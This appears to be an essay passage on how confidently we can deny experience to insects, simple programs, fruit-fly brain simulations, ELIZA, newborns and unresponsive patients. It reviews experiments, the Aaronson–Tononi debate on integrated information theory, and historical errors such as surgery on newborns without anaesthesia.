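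The sceptics' case is strongest when stated in terms of likelihood ratios. A cricket that grooms a burned antenna may reduce the damage, and a bee that weighs heat against sugar will collect more food for less injury. Natural selection would favour both behaviours whether or not the insects felt anything. If insects without experience would be just as likely to behave in these ways as insects with it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of such examples is evidence that insects have experience.

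This is a good reply to the claim that the experiments prove insects have experience, but it does not support the intuition that they have none. Similarly, the robot comparison shows that clever behaviour does not guarantee experience, but insects could still have it.

The comparison with blindsight also has weaknesses. Patients with blindsight do better than chance when pressed to guess, whereas a foraging bee uses vision without prompting to choose a flower, judge whether her body will fit through a gap and find her way home. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, cites growing evidence that completely unconscious perception and thought are rare in humans. If so, a sceptic who believes that bees learn, decide and remember without any experience is attributing to them something that seldom happens in humans, the only species that can tell us about its experience.

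The sceptic can answer that human brains may be unusual. Perhaps nearly all our perception is conscious because it passes through a system that insects lack. To decide between these views, we would need to find behaviour that experience makes more likely, and a way to check that experience has this effect in insects.

### How to separate felt from unfelt processing

Birch proposes starting with how conscious and unconscious perception differ in humans. His *facilitation hypothesis* is that, all else being equal, perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes it easier to exercise a cluster of abilities in relation to it. He describes three abilities that may belong to the cluster.

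*Trace conditioning* is learning to connect two stimuli separated by a gap in time. In the human experiments, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air on the eye one second later. Those who noticed the connection learned to blink at the right moment. People too distracted to notice it did not, although they could still learn when the tone and the puff overlapped. One replication attempt found that awareness also helped when the stimuli overlapped, but confirmed that people needed awareness to learn across the gap.

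*Rapid reversal learning* means adapting quickly when a rule switches. Researchers showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear. They kept people from being aware of some arrowheads by *masking* them, which usually means showing another image immediately afterwards. Masked arrowheads still biased people's responses toward the direction they pointed. But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned to predict the target's location from them and adjusted within 100 trials when the prediction reversed.

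*Cross-modal learning* means connecting information from different senses. Some experiments suggest that people find this easier when they are conscious of what they perceive, but others seem to show that people can do it unconsciously.

| Ability | Evidence from bees |
|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Honeybees connect a smell with sugar that arrives about 5 seconds later, but nobody has shown that they learn the length of the gap |
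| Rapid reversal learning | When researchers swap which colour means nectar, bees learn the new rule in well under 100 trials |
| Cross-modal learning | Bumblebees match shapes across smell and sight, though this could be partly innate |

Bumblebees can learn a time interval in other circumstances. After a first sip of sugar, they waited longer to try for the next when it usually came after 36 seconds than when it came after 6. So it is reasonable to suspect that bees are capable of full trace conditioning.

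A critic could still say that bees do all of this unconsciously, even though humans don't. Birch proposes testing this with masking, which means briefly showing bees a colour and then immediately showing them another image. If the bees could still use the colour for simpler learning but not for any of the tasks in the cluster, the pattern would match what happens in humans when a stimulus drops out of awareness.

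Bees cannot report whether a mask has worked, but Birch thinks researchers could infer this from which abilities it disrupts. If a mask disrupted only trace conditioning, it might have interfered with timing or memory. If it disrupted all the abilities linked to consciousness and spared the simpler ones, the best explanation would be that it had removed conscious perception. This second result would support the claims that the mask works and that bees normally perceive things consciously.

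This would give a likelihood ratio well above 1, because there is no obvious reason for an unconscious insect to lose just those abilities together. Nobody had done the experiments when Birch wrote in 2020, and he took neither side. He thought the evidence was building towards a strong case for bees, but that such a case was "some way off".

A similar test uses brain activity. When people hear a series of identical sounds and then a different one, their brains register the change even if they are unconscious. A second version of the test repeats a short pattern, three identical notes and then a different one, before switching to four identical notes. The last group contains no odd note, so it surprises only someone who has picked up the larger pattern. Chittka and colleagues report that the brain's response to this kind of surprise is linked to awareness in humans. So far, researchers have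 tested fruit flies only with the simpler first version, and the flies' brains responded.

Both proposals work only if experience affects what an animal can do. If it doesn't, no experiment on behaviour or thinking could detect experience in insects or any other animal. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, since experience could help bees and humans with different things.

Overgaard doubts that any measure of this sort can settle the question. Researchers can treat a behaviour or a pattern of brain activity as a sign of experience in humans only because people have reported what they felt. He thinks nobody can assume that the same sign indicates experience in a nervous system as different as an insect's. He regards approaches like Birch's as perhaps the best way forward, but only if different kinds of brain can produce experience, and theories disagree about that. If he is right,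 no such measure has shown that insects lack experience either.

### Where expert opinion stands

Specialist opinion on insect minds has shifted in more than one direction. Around 1900, several leading entomologists took insect minds seriously. The Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel credited ants with will and emotion, but thought only humans had full self-awareness. His opponent Albrecht Bethe denied that insects had memory, but said that if they did, it would be evidence of consciousness. Insects do have memory, but Chittka and colleagues agree with Forel that simple associative memory is not enough to show consciousness. After this early debate, interest faded as behaviourists persuaded psychologists to study only what they could observe directly.

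In a 1984 review, Eisemann and colleagues judged pain highly unlikely in any invertebrate, except possibly octopuses and their relatives. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, they acknowledged that they could not be certain, because nobody can share another organism's experience. Most of the experiments on bees, flies, ants and crickets described above came later.

Birch has become more willing to act on the possibility that insects are sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he classes adult insects as "sentience candidates", meaning that there is enough evidence to make their sentience a realistic possibility and to give people some idea of what precautions to take. Someone can accept this and still think that insects probably feel nothing.

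The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch helped launch in April 2024, is similarly cautious. Its signatories hold that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Someone who accepts Overgaard's argument will ask how the signatories could judge even the possibility without a way of detecting experience. The declaration also gives no probability, so people who put the chance of insect experience at 5% or at 80% could all sign it.

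Chittka and colleagues (2025) go slightly further. They write that formal certainty is impossible, but that evidence from emotion-like states, attention, sleep and other areas adds up to "an increasing probability" that insects have some form of experience. Their conclusion depends on these lines of evidence being at least partly independent, and on each being more likely if insects have experience than if they do not. The sceptics dispute the second condition, and nobody has yet published the masking results that could answer their objection. But the sceptics rely on arguments about robots, blindsight and brain structure, and no sceptic can claim that the matter is obvious.

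## Simple programs and theories of consciousness

Muehlhauser finds programs easier to judge than animals because researchers can read a program's code but cannot yet tell which computations an insect's brain performs. He is a functionalist, so he believes that the right program would be conscious whatever it ran on. He uses short pieces of code to work out what he thinks a program would need to be conscious.

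### A counter, Mario and a puzzle game

The logic of his first program takes four lines:

```
set my_pain to 0
repeat forever:
    add 1 to my_pain
    print "My current pain level is" and the value of my_pain
```

Muehlhauser describes a program that prints a rising pain level until someone stops it or the computer runs out of memory. He is sure that it feels nothing. To explain why, he renames its variable "my_pleasure" and then "flibbertygibbets", and the program still only counts. If the printed sentence did not repeat the variable's name, the computer would translate the pain and pleasure versions into identical instructions.

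This judgement hardly depends on the intuition. The only reason to suspect pain was the word "pain", which has no effect on what the program does. Similarly, the enemy's cry in the shooting game stopped being a sign of pain once we knew it was a recording.

His second example is a program that plays a Mario game. Its Mario dodges bullets, avoids pits, stomps on some enemies but not those with spiky shells, and picks one of many routes through the level. The program uses A* search. It keeps a list of partial routes and, for each one, adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. It repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total until it reaches the goal.

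Muehlhauser suspects that anyone who studies the method will share his intuition that this program has no experience either. The judgment depends more on intuition in this case, because the program really does compare routes and choose one, so "planning" is not a misleading label. Muehlhauser does not identify anything the program lacks. He points out that it arguably has many of the features people treat as strong signs of consciousness, and that a very simple procedure produces them all.

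His longest example comes from *MESH: Hero*, a puzzle game for which he once programmed extra objects. The player moves the Hero across a grid of tiles to an exit. If a bomb explodes nearby, the game checks whether the Hero has a shield and, if not, replaces him with a figure lying under a gravestone. One enemy, the Worm, compares its coordinates with the Hero's and moves a tile closer. One could say that the Worm wants to reach the Hero, but Muehlhauser does not think the Worm matters morally.

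He then imagines improving the Hero one step at a time:

| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Hero plans a route to the exit by searching through possible moves, like a chess computer |
| 2 | He knows only about objects in his line of sight, and explores to learn the rest |
| 3 | He moves smoothly, and checks a "skin" around his edge for contact every millisecond |
| 4 | One in a hundred skin pixels becomes a nociceptor, and contact there makes him move away |
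| 5 | He has a health score of 1,000, which falls by 1 for contact with the skin and by 5 for contact deeper inside |
| 6 | The nociceptors send signals to a "brain", which then triggers the movement away |

Muehlhauser does not think the Hero is conscious even after the sixth step. Yet by then the Hero seems to meet several of the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used to argue that fish are conscious. He has nociceptors, a brain that receives their signals, and a crude model of his own condition. Muehlhauser doesn't claim to have refuted Braithwaite, and he guesses she would agree that the Hero isn't conscious. But if she means something more by "nociception" or "mental representations" than what the Hero has, he wants to know which program would have it.

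One could ask the same about the eight criteria that Gibbons and colleagues applied to insects. The Hero already has nociceptors with a pathway to a brain, and a programmer could easily make him weigh damage against reward. However, meeting a criterion may still be evidence of pain in insects even if it is no evidence of pain in programs. A programmer who works from a list of signs of pain will produce those signs whether or not the program feels anything, but nobody built crickets to match such a list.

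Muehlhauser imagined further programs in the series and usually still felt that the Hero was not conscious. He began to worry when the program became too complicated for him to trace, for example because it had taught itself to play from raw pixels over millions of games. He also began to worry when he could trace the program but the way it worked seemed to capture the details of his own experience. He had only a rough sketch of such a program and gives it little weight.

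Goals, planning and damage signals did not change his mind. As with AlphaGo, he seems to judge this way because he can trace the program and recognises nothing in it that resembles his own experience. But he has no settled account of what to look for, because he finds every current theory of consciousness unsatisfying.

### Tomasik's grain of sand

Brian Tomasik, in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, disagrees with Muehlhauser about how to describe such programs. He considers the objection that a game character is just a collection of simple, unfeeling physical operations, and replies that we are too, since our cells can no more feel on their own than transistors can. He concludes that game characters and animals differ in degree of complexity.

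He finds faint versions of animal abilities in existing games. Many characters have "hit points", a count of how much more damage they can take, and some spend a turn strengthening their defences. He compares human sentience to a boulder and a present-day game character's to what might be a grain of sand. He thinks such characters collectively have some moral significance, but ranks them well below the main ethical problems of our time.

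Tomasik distinguishes between video game characters. A Goomba, an enemy in *Super Mario Bros.*, walks in one direction until it hits something and then turns round, much as a ball bounces. The Hammer Bros. turn to face Mario and eventually chase him. The easiest way to predict them is to assume that they know where he is and want to hit him, an approach that Dennett calls the "intentional stance". But Tomasik points out that the same approach works for search engines and corporations. He suspects that we may sympathise more with game characters because they look like animals.

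Critics often object that game characters cannot monitor their own states in the way conscious experience requires. Tomasik accepts that this might mean they don't matter much. But he doubts that monitoring is all that counts, and compares this view to caring about a team's manager and ignoring the workers. The comparison assumes what he needs to show, because workers have experiences whether or not a manager watches them, but it is disputed whether unmonitored processes involve any experience at all.

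Sentience also need not increase gradually with complexity. Water cools gradually, but water at 5°C is not slightly frozen. Experience might likewise require a minimum complexity that no game character reaches.

Tomasik thinks we can see sentience more or less clearly in many kinds of system, so he could answer that it is not a hidden property that switches on. Muehlhauser also describes his view of consciousness as "fuzzy". Even if the two agreed about every line of a game's code, they would still disagree about whether a faint resemblance to a mind is a tiny amount of mind or none.

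### Where to draw the line

In *What is it like to be a bug?* (2013), the economist John Quiggin describes a similar difficulty with living things. If we order organisms from viruses to humans, there is no obvious point at which consciousness begins, although most people think a creature is either conscious or not. Philosophers call this a sorites problem, after the puzzle of how many grains make a heap.

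Quiggin notes that the gradual loss of faith Nagel described is a change in people's beliefs, not in the animals. He reads Nagel as holding that each animal either has experience or doesn't, and asks whether Nagel really thinks the first experience suddenly occurred in some brain. Someone who thinks consciousness grew gradually, as eyesight did, doesn't have to suppose that it began so suddenly.

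A reader commenting on Quiggin's post extended the problem to game characters that trade, flee or defend themselves. The reader thought it sounded like vitalism to insist that bats are obviously conscious but that these characters cannot be, because they are algorithms. Vitalism is the old idea that living things contain a special force. But the reader was not comfortable calling the characters conscious either.

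In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers speculated that even a thermostat might have experience. Information processing becomes simpler as we move from humans to simpler animals and then to simple devices, and Chalmers saw no obvious point at which experience would vanish rather than become simpler too. A thermostat can register that a room is too cold, too warm or about right. If it has experience, he suggested, that experience would be correspondingly simple, with nothing like thought in it.

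Hofstadter, by contrast, used the thermostat to cast doubt on the mosquito's feelings. Anyone who accepts the comparison but is more confident that the mosquito has feelings than that the thermostat lacks them could instead conclude that the thermostat might have feelings.

Muehlhauser's series about the Hero starts with a simple program and adds features. At each step, it seems that one more small feature could not make an unconscious program conscious. But he believes that some program would be conscious, and enough steps would lead to one that does everything a human brain does. If he kept judging the programs unconscious, he would eventually be wrong by his own standards. If we instead start from a human and remove one small feature at a time, the same reasoning leads us to conclude that a thermostat is conscious. This way of judging small steps gives opposite results depending on where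 we start, so it cannot be reliable over a long series.

The two ends of the series can still differ, just as noon is day even though nobody can name the second at which day becomes night. The counting program could be a clear case of lacking experience even if some animals and programs are borderline. But the series cannot show that the program lacks experience, so we need another reason to be confident about the simplest cases.

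### Tiny networks as counterexamples

Some critics of theories of consciousness treat it as known that the simplest systems are not conscious. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) claim that for each theory they discuss, someone could design a tiny network that meets the theory's conditions but is not conscious.

Their simplest example concerns recurrent processing, in which signals travel back to neurons that helped produce them. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has argued that consciousness depends on this processing. Two neurons connected to each other form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, they are conscious. Herzog and colleagues assume that they are not, and conclude that recurrence is not sufficient.

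They make the same argument about other theories. Three interconnected neurons can fire in synchrony, and seven can run a "winner-take-all" competition, in which rival signals suppress one another until one prevails. Two neurons are enough to model a thermostat, which links perception to action.

If consciousness also requires attention, a small group of extra neurons could supply a simple form of it. Size alone does not seem to make a network conscious. If each neuron in a row connects only to its neighbours, there is no obvious reason why ten billion of them should be more conscious than three. Consciousness might instead require a certain complexity in the connections, but Herzog and colleagues describe a nine-neuron network that meets one proposed measure of that complexity.

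The argument depends on the premise that the tiny network is not conscious, but Herzog and colleagues offer no evidence for it. They say only that one "would not like to assign consciousness" to such networks. Because the argument assumes the intuition about simple systems, it cannot also support that intuition.

A theorist can avoid concluding that a simple recurrent program is conscious by treating recurrence as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues think this is probably true of most of the proposed conditions, but the theorist still has to say what else is needed. Muehlhauser describes his short programs as a generalisation of Herzog and colleagues' argument, and uses them mainly to press theorists for that kind of detail.

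Another response is to accept that tiny networks have a very small amount of consciousness, as Lamme has suggested. Herzog and colleagues then ask whether two conscious networks of three neurons each would, if connected, merge into one consciousness, remain two, or form new combinations. This objection is stronger than the original one because it relies on what we know from our own experience. A human brain contains enormous numbers of small loops, and a theory that makes each of them conscious has to explain why each of us seems to have a single unified experience.

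### The conscious grid

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, consciousness under this theory requires physical parts that affect one another through feedback loops. The theory equates the amount of consciousness with Φ (phi), a measure of how much information the parts integrate as a whole.

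In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that some very simple systems would have enormous values of Φ. One was a circuit for decoding a Reed–Solomon code, which computers use to correct errors in data. If this circuit were large enough, integrated information theory would imply that it was far more conscious than any human.

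Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page reply, which Aaronson discussed in a second post, *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the result and added that even a flat, square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a basic electronic component that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Aaronson reckoned that Φ for such a grid grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so quadrupling the gates would about double Φ. If the gates formed a single line, Φ would stay tiny however many there were.

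Tononi argued that common sense is a poor test of a scientific theory, since for thousands of years people found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. He thought a theory of consciousness should instead explain established facts about the brain. For example, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex. Yet removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, while removing the cortex eliminates it. His theory can explain this, because the cerebellum's connections seem badly suited to integrating information.

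Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum was not conscious, since it might have a rich consciousness of its own that nobody has noticed because it cannot speak. Tononi presumably found this too implausible to consider. But if he could rule out a conscious cerebellum for that reason, Aaronson could rule out a conscious grid for the same reason.

Tononi also tried to make the grid's consciousness seem more natural. When we stare at a blank wall, we are aware of countless points and of how near or far they are from one another. He thought the brain must have a physical structure that matches this experience, and that a grid has such a structure. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall is different from being one. He added that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, yet under the theory, gates arranged in a line are not conscious.

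### Whether a theory can do without intuitions

Aaronson's main argument was about what the word "conscious" means. Suppose someone invents a thermometer on which boiling water reads colder than ice. We would throw it away, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks we likewise start from clear cases of what is conscious, such as you, and what is not, such as a rock, a wall or Microsoft Word. On his view, a theory that gets these cases wrong must be describing something other than consciousness.

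The comparison with heat supports a weaker conclusion than this. In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson discusses Virgil Griffith's reply that even the coldest thing anyone has touched contains substantial heat. This is true, though people in the nineteenth century would have found it hard to accept. A good thermometer must show that boiling water is hotter than ice, but it need not show that ice has no heat.

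By analogy, it counts heavily against a theory if it implies that a simple grid is more conscious than a human, but much less if it implies that the grid is very slightly conscious. Aaronson wrote that he had never objected to panpsychism as such, the view that experience is present throughout nature, but that this theory's version was arbitrary and selective. His strongest argument shows only that simple programs should have less experience than we do, whereas the intuition is that they have none.

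"Conscious" also differs from "hot" in that each of us can learn what experience is from our own case, without an agreed example of something that lacks it. Someone who says that a rock has experience may well be wrong, but we understand the claim, and the speaker isn't misusing the word.

Aaronson has better evidence about the cerebellum, because people who have lost it can report that their experience has hardly changed. But to conclude that the cerebellum had no experience of its own, we also have to assume that it had no experiences that nobody could report. No experiment that relies on human reports can check this, so even Tononi's preferred facts depend on an assumption about where experience is absent.

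Researchers who compare theories using human reports rely on a safer assumption, that people can usually tell whether they are experiencing something. They can find out which brain processes accompany the experiences people report without assuming anything about grids or flies. To apply the result to a grid, they would have to decide whether the same processes matter in something that cannot report experiences, and they may have only an intuition to rely on.

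Even if Aaronson is right about his clear cases, insects are not among them. He lists fish and hypothetical AI systems among the hard cases that a theory would have to settle. If common sense can't settle whether fish are conscious, it presumably can't do so for flies either.

### Thirteen views of ELIZA

Researchers can look for agreement among many theories instead of relying on one. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Rethink Priorities, combined 13 "stances" on consciousness in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. The stances range from scientific theories to the informal idea that something is conscious if it seems like a person. Each treats certain features, such as intelligence or biological similarity, as evidence of consciousness. The model estimates whether a system has these features from 206 indicators that are easier to observe, such as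 whether it is made of carbon-based molecules.

The model starts with a one in six probability that each system is conscious, then adjusts it based on the indicators. Shiller and colleagues applied it to humans, chickens, the large language models of 2024 and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what people typed and following a fixed script to ask questions about them.

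| System | Probability after the evidence | Likelihood ratio for consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 |

A ratio of 0.05 means that the evidence is 20 times as probable if ELIZA is not conscious as if it is. Shiller and colleagues seem to have rounded ELIZA's probability up to 0.01 before calculating the ratio, and the unrounded figure gives about 0.03. They tentatively endorse the comparisons between systems and the direction of the evidence, but not the probabilities themselves, which depend heavily on the largely arbitrary starting point of one in six.

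No stance gave ELIZA a probability of consciousness above 0.03. Even the two stances that focus on intelligence and humanlike behaviour, which favoured consciousness in the 2024 language models, came out strongly against consciousness in ELIZA. These two should have been the most likely to classify a clever imitation as conscious. The broad agreement among stances is a better reason to deny that ELIZA has experience than the intuition that it obviously has none.

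The exact strength of the result is less certain. Shiller and colleagues answered the questions about ELIZA themselves, though few people would dispute what such a simple program can do. The model also treats related indicators as more independent than they are, which makes the result more extreme when a system lacks many of them at once, as ELIZA does. The 13 stances do not include panpsychism, whose supporters are most likely to disagree with the result.

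The model also cannot provide fully independent support for the intuition about ELIZA, because Shiller and colleagues used that intuition to judge the model. Researchers cannot check it against known cases of machine consciousness, so the team checked whether its results for familiar systems were plausible, and the low figure for ELIZA made them more confident in it. In a discussion of *Digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, a member of the team wrote that they would probably have reconsidered the starting probability if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all been implausible.

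The probabilities for chickens varied far more across stances, from 0.2 to 0.82. Shiller and colleagues did not apply the model to an insect, but stances that give such different results for chickens are unlikely to all imply that a fly feels nothing.

### Simulations of the fruit-fly brain

ELIZA and the enemy in the shooting game imitate only the outward behavior of something with a mind. Neuroscientists are now writing programs that copy the structure of an insect's nervous system, starting from a *connectome*, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them.

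The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes two simulations, from 2019 and 2022, that were built before anyone had a complete map of the adult fruit-fly brain. They covered about 14–15% of the fly's neurons and estimated many connections from how close the neurons lay to one another. Researchers now have the full map and can simulate the whole brain. *FPGAFly* (2026) presents a version with 166,700 neurons that runs on a single chip. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) examines what such a network can do without training.

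Simulated flies fall between the cases that people find easy to judge. Each simulated neuron may follow a simple rule, but nobody can trace what more than a hundred thousand of them are doing together. Muehlhauser began to worry about the Hero when he could no longer trace the program and its behavior was also sophisticated. A simulated fly is clearly too complex to trace, but its behavior may not yet be sophisticated enough to raise the same worry.

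The main theories would treat a fly and a faithful simulation of it differently. The table shows what seems to follow from each.

| View | What experience requires | The living fly | A faithful simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, if sufficient | Feedback between neurons | Conscious | Conscious, if simulated feedback counts |
| Global workspace theory | Making information widely available | Disputed | Same answer as for the fly, if function is what matters |
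| Barron and Klein's account | A model of the animal's own moving body | Conscious | Perhaps, if it has a real or simulated body to model |
| Integrated information theory | Physical parts that integrate information | Possibly conscious | Next to no experience on a digital computer |
| Views that require living tissue | The right kind of biology | Possibly conscious | Not conscious |

Researchers have begun to test parts of these views on connectomes. Klein and Barron now say that the insect brain's central complex and its mushroom bodies, which help insects learn, are important for experience. Kopel (2026), in *Does a label survive the loop?*, asked whether either is wired so that a signal could return to the neurons it came from before fading.

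Kopel imagined a walker that moves at random from neuron to neuron, favouring the stronger connections. In a male fly, the walker stayed in a group of 727 neurons, most of them from the central complex, for about 9.3 steps, longer than the 4.8 or so it needed to spread through the group. It left the mushroom bodies after about 3.5 steps, long before the 16.5 it would have needed to spread through them. By this measure, the central complex could hold a signal long enough for it to spread, but the mushroom bodies could not.

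Kopel then fixed five criteria in advance and tested them on a fly whose connections had not yet been examined. This fly met all five, one of them narrowly, but failed two when Kopel left out the weakest connections. Kopel stresses that passing the test is not evidence of experience. The test also cannot distinguish a fly from a simulated copy, because it depends only on the pattern of connections, which a simulation can reproduce exactly.

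Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, distinguish insects from simple programs. They write that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. On their theory, experience depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another, and simulating a fly does not connect those parts as a fly's neurons are connected. A machine whose hardware had the right feedback loops could have experience.

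A functionalist would reject this distinction. If the simulation does everything that matters in the fly's brain, the two should have the same experience or both have none. Suppose someone gives the fly a 10% chance of experience, as Muehlhauser did, and functionalism a one-in-three chance of being right. If these are independent, a perfect simulation would have about a 3% chance of experience through functionalism alone. Existing simulations simplify the neurons and may leave out something important, so their chance should be lower, but it may still be too high to call it obvious that they feel nothing.

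A defender of the intuition that the simulated fly has no experience could cite integrated information theory, but the theory also implies that Tononi's grid is conscious. Anyone who rejects the theory because the grid obviously feels nothing needs a different reason to deny experience to the simulation.

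## Past errors and how much weight the intuition can bear

No theory of consciousness can yet settle whether a fly feels anything, but we can look at how similar judgements have turned out. Philosophers and doctors have confidently denied experiences to animals, babies and injured adults, and later evidence has counted heavily against those denials. Users of an early chatbot may have made the opposite mistake of attributing experiences to it.

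### Descartes and the oyster

In November 1646, René Descartes wrote to William Cavendish, the Marquess of Newcastle, to explain why he did not believe that animals think. He considered the suggestion that animals might have some thought, though far less complete than ours, because their organs are much like ours. He replied that if animals thought as we do, they would also have immortal souls. He saw no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, and many, such as oysters and sponges, were "too imperfect for this to be credible".

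Descartes took it as obvious, without giving evidence, that oysters do not think, and he used this to deny thought to dogs, horses and monkeys as well. His main evidence against animal thought was that humans use words or other signs about whatever subject comes up, whereas he thought animals made signs only to express passions such as hunger or fear. In his view, a magpie that has learned to greet its mistress is only expressing its wish for a treat. He compared swallows and honeybees to clocks, which do not think but tell the time better than we can.

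Descartes knew that most people disagreed with him about animals. In 1640 he told his friend Marin Mersenne that we are so used to thinking animals have feelings like ours that it is hard to think otherwise. He thought we would lose this habit if we were familiar with machines that imitated us. So he distrusted the common intuition that dogs feel but relied on the intuition that oysters do not think, and he did not explain why one deserved more trust than the other.

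Scholars disagree about whether Descartes denied that animals feel or only that they think. In his letter to Cavendish he allows that dogs have fear, hope and joy, but he also holds that the bodily movements of such passions can occur without any thought. If he meant that a dog feels nothing when someone kicks it, almost every specialist would now say he was wrong.

Evolutionary biology did much to correct this error. Once biologists accepted that humans and dogs share ancestors and have similar brains, it became hard to believe that only one of them had experiences. It also became easy to reject the claim that either all animals have experiences or none do, so someone can now attribute experience to dogs and deny it to sponges, which have no neurons.

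Descartes's mistake about dogs does not show that intuitions about insects are wrong. He was wrong to reason from oysters to dogs, but his judgement about oysters could still be right. Similarly, someone can agree that he was wrong about dogs and still find it obvious that mosquitoes feel nothing.

### Surgery on newborns

As late as the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from that decade about an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. In 77% of cases, the babies received only a muscle relaxant, with or without nitrous oxide. A muscle relaxant stops a patient from moving but does not relieve pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic.

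Anand and Hickey set out the reasons doctors gave in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (1988, a reprint of their 1987 review). Early studies had concluded that newborns responded to painful stimuli without using the cortex. Some writers thought babies could not interpret pain as adults do because they would not remember it. Others argued that a high pain threshold would protect babies during birth. Many of a newborn's nerves also lack a full coating of myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals.

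Anand and Hickey found evidence against each of these arguments. Even in adults, signals of damage travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Missing myelin only slows the signals, and they have a shorter distance to travel in a baby. The nerve fibres that carry sensory signals to the cortex form connections there between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. Newborns were also more sensitive to painful procedures than babies aged 3 to 12 months, which does not fit the idea that newborns have a high pain threshold.

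The argument about memory also failed. In one randomised study, 90% of babies circumcised without anaesthetic behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. The pain of the operation itself seems to have had a lasting effect. Soreness from the wound might explain the first result, but in a similar study, babies who had received a local anaesthetic were calmer and more attentive for two days, long after the drug must have worn off.

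Trials of anaesthesia did the most to change how newborns were anaesthetised. During surgery under minimal anaesthesia, newborns released three to five times as much stress hormone as adults. Anand and his colleagues then compared 16 premature babies who had heart surgery under nitrous oxide, with or without the strong painkiller fentanyl. Those given fentanyl had fewer complications and needed less help breathing afterwards.

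Anand and Hickey wrote that their data could not establish whether newborns subjectively experience pain as older children and adults do. They still concluded that humane considerations should apply as forcefully to babies as to anyone else. Babies who received anaesthetics in the trials recovered better, so doctors had a reason to use them even if they doubted that babies felt pain.

Parents also helped bring about the change. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) describes how Jill Lawson campaigned after her premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died.

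It is easy to exaggerate how many doctors believed that newborns felt nothing. According to *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, clinicians in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* mentions a survey of paediatric anaesthetists from the late 1980s in which at most 13% thought that newborns felt no pain. Anand and Hickey's review may have changed some minds by then. Doctors could also have withheld anaesthesia because they feared it would kill the baby.

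The doctors who denied that newborns feel pain relied on arguments about nerves, reflexes and memory, not on an immediate impression. Most people who see a baby scream during an injection think it is in pain, and that impression is probably right. The case therefore does not support a general distrust of intuition. It does count against some of the reasons people give for the intuition that insects have no experience, such as that a simple nervous system can only produce reflexes.

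Researchers can test such reasons one at a time in insects, as Anand and Hickey did for babies, and experiments on injured crickets and flies have begun to do this. But much of the evidence about babies depended on a comparison with adults. A surge of stress hormones suggests pain in a newborn because it accompanies pain in older patients, who can describe what they feel, and because a newborn has the same kind of brain at an earlier stage. No kind of insect can describe its pain, so researchers cannot interpret an ant's response to injury in the same way.

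### Patients who cannot respond

Birch opens *The Edge of Sentience* with the case of Kate Bainbridge, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) retell in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. In their account, doctors wrongly assumed that she was not conscious and subjected her to months of agonising intubation without sedation. She eventually recovered enough to describe the experience.

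Many patients never recover the ability to communicate, so researchers have looked for awareness in their brain activity. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the best-known case, which Adrian Owen and his colleagues published in 2006. A 23-year-old woman had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. She was sometimes awake but showed no sign of awareness. While she lay in a brain scanner, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced brain activity similar to that of healthy volunteers.

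Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for responses to commands in the brain activity of 353 adults at six centres. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, EEG, which records its electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity.

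Of the 60 patients who responded, 32 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The other 28 were among 140 patients diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state. So one in five of the patients whom trained examiners had classed as unconscious could apparently understand and follow an instruction. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper, puts the figure at up to one in four, which better fits the whole group, including patients who had already shown signs of awareness. Neither figure measures what share of conscious patients examiners had classed as unconscious.

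The true share may be higher or lower. The sample was not random, and the rate across all 241 patients ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The tests also missed more than 60% of the patients who did follow commands at the bedside. Passing required minutes of concentration, which may be harder than moving a hand once. Among patients who gave no visible response, researchers found hidden responses in 46% of those who had both MRI and EEG, compared with 18% of those who had only MRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. More testing seems to have uncovered more awareness, although the patients who had both tests may also have differed in other ways.

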